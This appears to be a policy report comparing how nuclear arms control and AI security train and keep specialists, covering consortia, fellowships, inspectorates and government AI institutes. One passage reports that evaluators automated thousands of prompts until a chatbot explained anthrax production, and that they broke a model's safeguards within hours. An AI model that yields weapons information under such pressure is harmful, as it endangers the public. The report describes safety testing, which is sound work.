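The stewardship programme's rapid growth is due to end in 2027. All of that year's increase would go to upgrading a classified computer at Oak Ridge that models enrichment plants. After that, the plan adds 2 per cent a year, which may only match inflation.

It is hard to tell how well the programme works. NNSA promised to assess the laboratories' capabilities every year, and the National Academies wanted those assessments to look at least ten years ahead. The 2027 request covers the programme's buildings, equipment and models, but not how many people the programme has trained or how many of them have stayed.

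It also covers only part of the expertise that declined. It teaches scientists to recognise a secret weapons programme, which they can do from outside a country and without its agreement. Treaty inspectors need other skills, and their work comes under the second budget in the table, which fell by 13 per cent in the fiscal year when New START expired. That budget still pays for some useful preparation. NNSA is refurbishing a building where engineers can test monitoring equipment and rehearse its use. The building is at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, and NNSA plans to finish the work in 2027.

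### Paying for research when there is no treaty

In a 2021 study, a National Academies committee advised NNSA to fund verification research steadily "regardless of the current treaty enforcement or future treaty negotiation activity". NNSA's early-stage research on the subject had just stopped for a year. The committee also wanted engineers to work on the most ambitious methods alongside the simpler ones, because finishing the simpler ones first would add years.

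NNSA follows this advice most easily where it needs no partner. Its 2027 request describes tools for detecting foreign weapons work "irrespective of treaties or agreements", which the government would want even if it never signed another treaty. Warhead confirmation has no use outside such agreements, so keeping the skill depends on someone deciding to pay for it even though it may go unused for a decade.

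Test beds lower the cost of that decision. A test bed is a place where researchers can try their instruments on real materials or working equipment. NNSA had set up seven by 2020 and was developing an eighth:

- In Nevada, teams handle uranium and set off conventional explosions underground to study the signals they produce.
- At a site in Idaho they process plutonium.
- At Oak Ridge they measure what escapes from a working reactor and from a plant that separates its products.
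- In a mine at Boulby in northern England, American and British scientists work on detecting reactors from a distance.

Other agencies use the test beds free of charge and help plan each round of experiments months ahead. One NNSA office has used a test bed to train inspection teams, and students can do research at some of the sites. So inspectors, engineers and students who would otherwise work apart get to know each other and each other's equipment.

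That contact matters because much of this research never reaches the people it is for. In 2017, GAO looked at 91 NNSA non-proliferation projects and found that 33 had passed their technology to a user, and that users had put only 17 of those technologies into service. Some of the projects never had an intended user.

The 2021 committee wanted another test bed for verifying warheads, open to universities, companies and foreign researchers. It proposed that one group of testers try to defeat each method and another referee the results. Foreign researchers would be especially useful, since a method must convince the other side too, but they are the hardest visitors to admit to a nuclear weapons site. In the final study, the National Academies reported that Congress was interested in expanding the test beds.

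### Five-year university consortia

In 2009 Congress began giving NNSA $15 million a year for universities. NNSA used it to create consortia, groups of universities that train students with the national laboratories. The first, led by the University of California, Berkeley, began in 2011. Two more followed in 2014, led by North Carolina State University and the University of Michigan. Each received $5 million a year for five years, long enough to cover most of a doctorate.

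Every fellow in the Berkeley consortium has an academic adviser and a mentor at a laboratory. Students must attend a summer programme at a laboratory and a short course on nuclear policy, where some have taken part in a mock congressional hearing. Vujic and Goldblum (2021), in *Educating the Next Generation of Nuclear Experts*, report that in its first ten years the consortium supported 551 people, who completed 311 degrees, including 114 doctorates. About 43 per cent of its alumni were working in national laboratories or elsewhere in government. Both writers were at Berkeley and had an interest in good results.

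How successful the consortia look depends on who is counted:

| Group | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley consortium's alumni | Working in a laboratory or government in early 2021 | About 43% |
| Everyone the Berkeley consortium had supported (551) | Had ever taken such a job (131) | 24% |
| Degrees from all the consortia by 2020 (440) | New careers in national laboratories (more than 115) | About 26% |
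| Students at all the consortia by 2020 (more than 750) | Any job related to non-proliferation (more than 250) | About a third |

The 43 per cent figure probably leaves out people who had not finished a degree, and the 551 may include staff and students who were still enrolled, so the true conversion rate lies between 43 per cent and the rate based on all 551. The Berkeley consortium had received $50 million by then, or about $380,000 for each person who took a laboratory or government job, though the money also paid for research that produced 364 scientific papers.

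The National Academies committee liked the consortia but could not say whether they were succeeding. NNSA counted students, degrees and first jobs, but told the committee that these figures were not targets. Nobody had worked out how many graduates the laboratories needed, or how many would have gone there without the consortia. The committee recommended setting benchmarks, as the National Science Foundation does by comparing each of its research centres with the record of earlier ones.

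The consortia sent about 115 people to the laboratories in ten years, or 11 or 12 a year. If a tenth of such specialists left each year, that intake would sustain a group of roughly 115 across all the laboratories. Whether that is enough depends on how many specialists the laboratories need and how many they recruit in other ways.

The laboratories also bore most of the cost of looking after the students, because they could not receive consortium grants and NNSA gave them only about $1 million a year in total to manage the partnership. Laboratory scientists who mentored students therefore had to take the time from other projects. When research budgets tighten, mentoring may be among the first activities cut.

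The consortia have nevertheless lasted, partly because they spread money around the country. NNSA told the committee that members of Congress value university grants in their districts, and that universities without a grant lobby for the programme to grow. NNSA has also renewed the grants at different times, so they do not all expire at once. In June 2024 it awarded up to $50 million over five years to groups led by Georgia Tech and the University of Tennessee, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA grants nonproliferation-related funds to two university consortia* (2024). In December 2025 it gave the Berkeley group, now nine universities, another $25 million over five years, the group's fourth award (NNSA, 2025). A fourth consortium, for tracing nuclear material to its source, is due in 2027.

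Each new round of grants can also change which subjects are funded. The 2014 consortia had narrower aims than Berkeley's, and the 2019 ones took up data science and robotics. The study of nuclear explosions through seismic waves, which once had larger university programmes of its own, became a small part of one consortium.

### Fellowships and where their alumni go

Consortia mainly produce scientists for laboratories. Placement fellowships bring people into policy offices, and three are well known in this field.

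The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, founded in 1987 and named after a former ACDA official, places recent graduates with arms control and security organisations in Washington for six to nine months. Private donors pay the fellows' salaries and health insurance. The fellowship has supported about 200 people, a handful each year. Its hosts have included the Arms Control Association and the Federation of American Scientists. Several hosts depend on the same few foundations, so jobs for former fellows become scarce when a large donor leaves, as MacArthur did.

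Since about 2010, the Stanton Foundation has funded year-long nuclear security fellowships for doctoral students, recent PhDs and junior professors at places such as Harvard, MIT, Stanford and the RAND Corporation. It has also endowed university chairs, which give at least a few fellows an academic post to move into. Vipin Narang, a political scientist, held a fellowship at Stanford, later took a Stanton chair at MIT and helped to run nuclear policy at the Pentagon under President Biden.

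The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs by far the largest scheme. It began in 1973 with a few scientists in Congress and now places more than 200 fellows a year, most of them in federal agencies, which pay for the fellows they host. Most serve one year and can stay for a second. AAAS has estimated that 40 to 50 per cent continue working in policy, while others return to research or move into new fields.

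That estimate is the closest any of the three comes to a conversion rate, but it counts policy work in health, energy and agriculture as well as weapons. A biologist who moves from the State Department to the Food and Drug Administration therefore counts as a success for AAAS, even though arms control loses them. Scoville and Stanton are easier to judge by their prominent alumni, but those people were probably unusually able and committed before they applied. Comparing applicants each scheme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected would show more clearly what the fellowship itself achieved.

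NNSA has its own graduate fellowship, which lasts about a year. The agency's non-proliferation budget was to contribute $4.5 million to it in 2027. PNNL, the laboratory that runs the fellowship, describes a 2025–26 fellow who worked on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, civil nuclear trade agreements and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports. Fellows train inside an agency that hires for the same kind of work, whereas the State Department in 2008 had excellent fellows but almost no entry-level posts to offer them.

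### Inspectors with a seven-year limit

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, pays its inspectors from member states' contributions but normally lets nobody serve for more than seven years. Member states wanted to avoid a permanent bureaucracy, share the posts among countries and keep bringing in people with recent experience. The organisation preparing for the test ban treaty has a similar limit.

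A limit costs more experience than the turnover suggests. If an inspectorate has N members who each stay exactly seven years, N/7 leave every year, or about 14 per cent. Their lengths of service are spread evenly between zero and seven years, so the average is

7 / 2 = 3.5 years

If the same 14 per cent left each year but newcomers and veterans were equally likely to go, average service would settle at about seven years, because some people would stay for 15 or 20. Both inspectorates would recruit and train the same number of people, but the one with the limit would have half the average experience, and nobody in it would remember a dispute from eight years ago.

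When Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013, nearly all the inspectors whom the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had hired when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 had left. On 27 September, the OPCW's Executive Council authorised it to rehire, on short contracts, inspectors whose service had recently ended. This was possible because many of them still worked in the field and knew the OPCW's procedures. Member states had also allowed some extensions for inspectors who were overseeing the destruction of large stocks.

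Countries that employ former IAEA inspectors gain their knowledge. The American government also lends the agency experts at no charge, and they come home knowing which instruments its inspectors need. Around 2020, NNSA spent about $6.5 million a year preparing Americans for safeguards work at the IAEA and the national laboratories. Limiting how long staff can serve at the IAEA does less harm when specialists have jobs to return to in the same field than when their country has only two professorships in it.

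### A roster for Iraq

The United Nations tried a cheaper design, in which most of the experts kept their ordinary jobs. Its inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back. A year later the Security Council replaced their organisation with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. A small share of Iraq's oil revenue funded UNMOVIC, so it did not have to ask governments for money every year.

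UNMOVIC kept a small staff in New York and trained a roster of outside experts it could call up. By late 2002 well over 200 people from dozens of countries had taken its courses, although it had never carried out an inspection. The courses covered the history of Iraq's weapons programmes, the rules of inspection and how to work in a mixed team.

The Security Council demanded new inspections on 8 November 2002, and they began 19 days later. Over the next 16 weeks the teams made 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found no evidence that Iraq had revived its banned programmes, and American investigators later reached much the same conclusion about its stocks of weapons. The roster had worked as its designers intended, but the United States and Britain invaded despite the inspectors' findings.

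UNMOVIC kept training inspectors after the invasion of Iraq, though it had no inspections for them to carry out. In 2006 an independent commission led by Blix proposed that the Security Council keep a small technical unit with a network of trained inspectors who could work in any country. The Council closed UNMOVIC on 29 June 2007, by 14 votes to none with Russia abstaining. Iraq's new government had objected to paying for it, and the United States and Britain considered the matter settled. The staff left behind a long written history of Iraq's weapons programmes, but nobody took over the roster of trained inspectors.

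Some of UNMOVIC's people stayed available because other employers kept them in the field. In 2013 the UN secretary-general chose Åke Sellström to investigate the use of chemical weapons in Syria. Sellström, a Swedish scientist who had inspected in Iraq in the 1990s and advised UNMOVIC, was working at a university centre for research on such weapons. Most of his team came from the OPCW. UNMOVIC had also trained experts on biological weapons and missiles, but those fields had no international inspectorate that could lend staff.

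## How AI security experts are trained and employed today

AI has no international inspectorate. Governments, companies and non-profit groups each employ their own AI security specialists, many of whom trained in programmes only a few years old. Much of their work is finding out whether a new AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, ideally before a company releases the model.

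### How evaluators test a model

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, so the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The institute's testers also broke through the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours.

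Getting past a refusal is only one part of the work. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI*, a job advertisement, and a staffing study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggest that a full evaluation goes roughly like this:

1. Specialists choose a danger and design tasks that a real attacker would have to complete, such as breaking into a company's network.
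2. Engineers build a simulated network and give the model the tools a human hacker would use.
3. They try out different software around the model, because a model with poor tools may look harmless when it is not.
4. They run the tasks and read the records, which can fill hundreds of pages, to see whether the model really solved a problem, got there by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.
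5. They attack the safeguards separately, as the anthrax team did.
6. They report weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them.

In the spring of 2026, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less time than the roughly 20 hours a skilled human would need. Part of an evaluator's work probably depends on tacit knowledge, as warhead design does, because evaluators have to develop a sense of when a model could have done better. Evaluators also write some of their skill into software. AISI gives away its testing framework, Inspect, which other governments' institutes and independent evaluators use.

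### Fellowships in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit organisation, places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Placements last up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*, a grant listing, puts the pay at $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, with extra money for health care. More than 80 fellows have started placements since 2022, and Horizon was preparing another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort, according to its *Senior Program Associate*.

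The same job advertisement reports a placement rate of 100 per cent, which means that every fellow found a host office, not that every fellow stayed in the field afterwards. On retention, Horizon says only that "a large majority" of alumni stay in policy and public service. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an informal online reference, puts that share at 90 per cent, but its count of more than 150 placements does not match Horizon's own total.

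TechCongress, a fellowship programme founded by a former congressional aide, reports that by June 2025 it had placed 123 technologists with members and committees of Congress, and that 30 of them, or 24 per cent, had become full-time congressional staff. The share who stayed in technology policy is higher, because some of the others took jobs in the field elsewhere. The 2026 cohort had 15 fellows, whose subjects ranged from defence technology to climate, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Early-career fellows served from January to October at an annual rate of $73,500, and mid-career fellows received $96,720 (TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*).

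The science fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) are much larger, with more than 250 places a year (STPF Alumni, *Who We Are*), though most of the fellows work on other subjects. For 2026–27, AAAS added a group for AI in the legislative branch. It also began to offer places outside government, in think tanks, non-profit groups and companies (Vanderbilt University School of Medicine, *STPF Application Is Now Open*, 2025). These places could matter if federal agencies decide to host fewer fellows. For now, the hosts still include the Defense, Energy, State and Homeland Security departments (AAAS, *STPF Program Managers*). The government also runs its own scheme, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, which sent 17 technologists to ten agencies for a year in 2026 (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*, 2026).

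### Research training

Most technical newcomers to AI safety start outside government. MATS, a non-profit programme based in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers with researchers from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from AISI and from independent groups. MATS counted 446 fellows in its first four years. Fellows in the summer 2026 group received $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. Fellows in the autumn group received $5,000 a month for ten weeks.

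After those weeks, more than 80 per cent of fellows receive an extension of six to 12 months at $7,680 a month, according to MATS, which brings their total training to between eight and 15 months. In 2026 the programme went from two groups a year to three. A group has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?* by MATS selection analysis. If the groups stay that size, MATS will train about 360 people a year, nearly as many as in its first four years combined.

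The programme has almost one mentor for each fellow, which suits a craft people learn by working beside someone experienced. But the mentors have other jobs, so the programme can grow only as fast as their employers let them take on fellows. The nuclear weapons laboratories faced the same difficulty with students from the university consortia.

MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that about 10 per cent have helped to found an organisation in the field, such as the evaluator Apollo Research. Its analysts warn that their 2025 alumni survey, with 123 replies, leaned heavily towards people who had done well. The "AI safety or security" category also includes alumni at both companies such as Anthropic and government bodies such as AISI, although only those in government add to what a government knows.

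Policy researchers have similar routes. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford University and is now independent and based in London, runs three-month fellowships. The Constellation Institute in Berkeley has relaunched its Astra Fellowship to help AI safety employers find and hire people, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

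| Programme | Latest cohort | Length | Pay | Who pays | Where alumni go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 35 | Up to two years | $113,000 a year; juniors $75,000 | Private donors | "A large majority" stay in policy |
| TechCongress | 15 | Ten months for early-career fellows | $73,500 a year; mid-career $96,720 | Private donors | 24% joined congressional staff |
| AAAS, all subjects | More than 250 a year | One year, renewable once | Varies by host | Mostly the host agencies | 40 to 50% stay in policy |
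| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 17 | One year | Federal salary | Government | No published rate found |
| MATS | About 120 | 10 to 12 weeks, then usually 6 to 12 months | $5,000 a month, then $7,680 | Private donors | About 80% work in AI safety or security |

### Britain's institute

AISI is the largest government body of its kind. In 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advertisement for its next director. The New York Times put the total at roughly 100, which matches the number of technical staff alone. The government has committed £360 million to the institute. AISI also funds outside research, and one of its grant programmes has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams.

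British civil servants are normally hired through open competition. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces that rule, that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The commission let the institute appoint a small number of specialists without open competition, within agreed limits on the type of job and after technical and behavioural interviews. It later raised the number and extended the method to other bodies, as the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains. Former State Department officials had asked for much the same hiring authority in 2008.

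These fast appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 well-paid AISI appointments between April and October 2025, all for 24 months, including the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several engineers. If a whole team worked on such terms with evenly staggered start dates, half of its members would reach the end of their contracts every year, and the average member would have been there for 12 months, compared with three and a half years under the chemical weapons inspectorate's limit. Some of the 15 may win permanent posts in open competition, and many of their colleagues joined by other routes. Civil servants, for example, can join on loan from their departments and take what they have learned back with them.

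Most pay offers from the AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*. At the top of that range, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a special "technical allowance", which does not count towards the employer's pension contribution.

The institute has so far survived two changes of prime minister. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, announced it in November 2023. Labour won the 2024 election, kept it and changed its name from "Safety" to "Security". It was still in place when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in 2026. Its leadership has changed more often. In May 2026 Adam Beaumont, who came from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director, and Jade Leung was chief technology officer. Leung became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By the end of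 November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

### The American centre

The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been renamed twice in three years. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers and focuses on cybersecurity, biological threats and chemical weapons.

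Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that CAISI had some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. It had about $15 million for the year, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from a federal loan. AISI had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. If that comparison covers all of AISI's employees, the American centre would have about 65 people at most.

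The Institute for Progress estimated what the centre would need to do everything that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. A minimal version would cost $26 million a year and a full one $84 million. The estimate allows about $350,000 a year for each employee, then adds 10 per cent for overheads, and on top of that 18 per cent for contractors, grants and computing. Working backwards, the full version would employ roughly

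84 / (0.35 × 1.10 × 1.18) ≈ 185 people

and the minimal one about 57. The full version would therefore be about the size of AISI. The think tank wants a bigger centre, but its assumptions are open to inspection, and it probably overstates the cost of support staff by giving everyone a senior specialist's salary.

The administration proposed raising the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 while cutting the budget for NIST's laboratories as a whole from $844 million to $729 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). NIST had already lost more than 700 positions by early 2026, CyberScoop reports. Its information technology laboratory, which works on cybersecurity and encryption, lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 on staff.

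Leadership has been a bigger problem than money. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration disliked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, noted in a letter to the commerce secretary that NIST's director was standing in, which gave the centre its third head in about four months. By comparison, Andrew Semmel worked under five heads in nearly five years at the State Department.

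In June, according to Transformer, the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The ban was either partial or short, since a NIST list shows later assessments of Chinese models, one done jointly with AISI. Khanna complained in August that these no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Members of both parties valued the reports. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the office of Senator Budd, a Republican, praised the centre for publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones.

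When the government did act on a dangerous model, people outside CAISI made the decision. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and CAISI seems to have tested a model only days before Anthropic took it offline. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among White House aides, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluations had little influence.

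### Brussels, universities and companies

The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including engineers, lawyers, economists and administrators. It advertised for technology specialists as contract agents, whom the Commission usually employs for a limited number of years.

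University centres are fewer, and not all have lasted. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. One of its researchers, Remco Zwetsloot, later co-founded Horizon. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where GovAI began, closed in April 2024. The university's philosophy faculty had stopped it from raising money or hiring since 2020, so it could not replace people who left. GovAI had already moved out of the university and continued operating.

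OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ their own safety teams, which have direct access to the companies' models and training methods. AISI's researchers are not told how companies train their models. Reliable counts of the company teams are hard to find, partly because the same people often work on both safety and making models more useful.

Some experts work outside the companies and governments, at independent evaluators such as Apollo Research in London and METR in Berkeley. These evaluators are part of the AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers and regulators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the industry's size in Britain at 12,500 jobs. Few of these workers are likely to be testing for weapons risks, since the figure covers assurance for every kind of AI system.

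All these employers recruit from one small labour market. AISI has hired from OpenAI and Google, and the American centre has hired from OpenAI and Anthropic, though its hire from Anthropic stayed only four days. People also move from government to the companies. In 2026 Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to ask the government why Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI, had sold his Anthropic shares to avoid a conflict of interest. The company's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to possibly $900 billion by May 2026.

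### People who know AI and a second field

Expertise in both AI and security is easiest to find in cybersecurity. AISI's cyber researchers need practical security and programming skills, and they earn between £85,000 and £135,000. Applicants must have a strong interest in making AI systems safe, but experience in AI safety is only desirable, so the institute seems willing to teach security specialists about AI. It also studies chemical and biological misuse, and its staff include people from the intelligence agencies.

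The United States has tried to combine the fields by bringing agencies together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a group that joins the Commerce Department's AI testers with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The group was still growing in May 2026. It relies on other departments to keep their own nuclear, chemical and biological specialists, much as the negotiators of the Iran agreement relied on the Energy Department's laboratories.

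The Horizon training programme covers AI and biotechnology, and MATS opened a biosecurity track in autumn 2026. Training in nuclear policy is much harder to find. Nuclear specialists who want to learn about AI, and AI specialists who want to learn about nuclear policy, mostly have to arrange it themselves.

The scarcest combination of skills may be AI and treaty verification. If governments agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, someone would have to check what a data centre was computing without seeing its owner's secrets, a problem similar to confirming a warhead behind an information barrier. Researchers at Oxford University and at RAND, a policy research organisation, published long studies on this in 2025. Nobody seems to have counted the people working on it, but they probably number in the dozens. AISI's advertisement lists its research subjects as cyber, chemical and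 biological risks, alignment, control and societal resilience, but doesn't mention verification of agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri include verification among the underdeveloped subjects and would like AISI to work on it with ARIA.

### What could shrink the system

The American fellowships and research programmes depend heavily on one source of money. According to Longterm Wiki, Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures is also Open Philanthropy's main funder, so both grants came largely from the same source. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has also made large grants to MATS and GovAI, and it is the primary funder of Transformer, whose reporting on CAISI is cited above. Its total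 share of the field's income is not public, but an organisation that lost its funding would have few donors of similar size to approach.

Governments cannot match company pay. AISI pays staff below its leadership at most £145,000, or about $195,000. The American government's ordinary ceiling is almost the same, $195,200, though NIST can pay a few senior scientists more. Many of AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and a package of $2 million a year is about ten times either of these salaries.

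British and American officials have responded by planning for people to leave. Some of AISI's staff call their time there a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used the same phrase when he told a House committee that CAISI needed money to attract talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reports. Short stays make the lower pay easier to accept, but they also mean governments must keep recruiting.

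A change in political mood can reduce the government's expertise faster than either of these. *The Unraveling of Public Science*, by the Partnership for Public Service, reports that 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, mathematics or health left the federal government between December 2024 and the end of 2025. Officials recorded most of the departures as voluntary, but the organisation thinks that fear of dismissal, disagreement with policy and buyouts explain many of them.

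Politics in one country can also interrupt AI security work in another. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the prime minister had to answer questions about it in Parliament (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain that the White House had asked the leading companies to keep new models from the British until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. It had the staff and money to test the models throughout but lacked access, like the American inspectors who had the skill to inspect Russian missile bases after 2022 but could not visit them.

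The supply of students is shrinking too, at least in the United States. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Graduate programmes lost 27 per cent of their students over two years. The National Science Foundation expects to award 1,500 graduate research fellowships next year, down from nearly 2,600 in 2026, AIP's *FYI* reports. AI security could still fill its posts from a small fraction of the remaining students, because the field employs only hundreds or a few thousand people. The fall in graduate numbers deserves more attention than the undergraduate one, because evaluators and MATS fellows often have research training, and a smaller graduating class would give companies a reason to bid even higher for the best of them.

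### Laws and promises

Evaluators will have steady work if someone is required to use them, and Europe has gone furthest toward such a requirement. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Companies therefore cannot simply withdraw their cooperation. However, the law does not set a number of inspections, so the number of evaluators the Commission needs will depend on how often it chooses to inspect models.

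Most other demand depends on voluntary cooperation. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power.

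Washington has also relied on agreements with companies. An executive order asks developers to submit new models for review but does not require it. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that in the autumn the White House reached an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six developers and set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry it out. The force may let the industry create a body to set and police its own standards. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority, so a later president could drop it without asking Congress.

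Two proposals in Congress would make some of this demand permanent. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI and its duties into law and authorise up to $20 million for it, the most that House rules allowed. A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and require the leading AI companies to hire a government-licensed auditor, though the companies would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The sponsors had not formally introduced the draft by July 2026, and Transformer judged that a clause overriding state laws left it almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

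Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a route for Britain that needs less legislation. AISI would set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, the national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them, and government departments would buy from the certified firms. Ministers would first have to widen AISI's mandate, which currently covers security research.

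## Which pipeline designs would survive a loss of money or attention

Certified firms would have government departments as regular customers, which few arms control specialists ever had. But AI security has grown up in generous years, and nobody knows how its fellowships and institutes would cope with lean ones. The nuclear record suggests five events to test them against:

1. The largest funder leaves, as the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear policy.
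2. The government turns hostile or loses interest. ACDA met with both before it closed.
3. There is no agreement to negotiate, so specialists seem to have little to do, like the State Department's arms control bureau in 2004.
4. The career system rewards generalists, as the Foreign Service does.
5. The people who built the field retire, as Germany's peace-research physicists did.

### Six designs compared

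The table applies these tests to six ways of training or keeping experts. A "standing technical institute" means a body with its own specialist staff and a continuing budget, such as Britain's AISI. A "reserve roster" is a list of trained outsiders, like the one the United Nations kept for Iraq. "Thin" marks a rating that rests on a single case or a few years of evidence.

| Design | Largest funder leaves | Hostile or indifferent government | Nothing to negotiate | Careers favour generalists | First generation retires |
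|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement fellowships | Weak: a few donors pay, except where host agencies do | Weak: federal offices can stop hosting, though Congress may continue | Mixed: fellows can study, but few find posts | Weak: a fellowship does not change whom an office promotes | Mixed: young people arrive, but may find nobody to teach them (thin) |
| Standing technical institutes | Mixed: most have one main paymaster | Mixed: AISI has outlasted two prime ministers, while its American counterpart lost two heads in 2026 (thin) | Strong if someone else wants the work, as with seismology | Strong: specialists can run the place | Mixed: German institutes mostly did not refill technical posts |
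| Independent agency | Strong: Congress rarely closes agencies to save money | Weak: ACDA lost its leaders, then its existence | Weak: critics call an idle agency pointless | Strong: it can have its own career ladder | Mixed: ACDA had no formal training programme (thin) |
| University consortia | Mixed: one agency pays, but grants expire at different times and Congress likes them | Strong so far (thin) | Strong: students still take degrees | Mixed: laboratories want specialists, but policy offices hire few | Strong while laboratories can spare mentors |
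| Reserve roster | Weak: one source of money paid for the only large example (thin) | Weak: the Security Council closed it (thin) | Mixed: it worked for three years, then staff resigned (thin) | Strong: members have careers elsewhere | Weak: someone must keep training replacements (thin) |
| Stewardship funding | Strong for warheads; thin for detecting foreign weapons work | Strong for warheads: presidents of both parties have paid for it | Strong: the work does not depend on a treaty | Strong: laboratories promote specialists | Mixed: the laboratories lost many people in the 1990s but kept some teachers |

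Stewardship funding is the most likely to survive a loss of money or attention, but it suits work that a government wants done whether or not other countries cooperate. Fellowships, which AI security relies on heavily, are the least likely to survive. They are cheap and quick to start, and they bring in people whom ordinary hiring rules would miss, but whether those people stay depends on employers that the fellowships don't control.

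Several ratings are open to dispute, especially those for the independent agency and the roster.

### Agencies and their enemies

An independent agency looks like a natural defence against politicians, and there is some statistical support for it. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, followed 416 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 250 closed during the period. Agencies that Congress had shielded from the president lasted longer. Lewis modelled the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so the exponential of each estimate is the number by which a feature multiplies the expected lifetime:

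- A founding law, as opposed to an order from the president or a department, gives exp(0.49), or about 1.6.
- Fixed terms for leaders give exp(0.43), or about 1.5, though this is the least certain estimate.
- A limit on how many leaders may belong to one party gives exp(1.16), or about 3.2.

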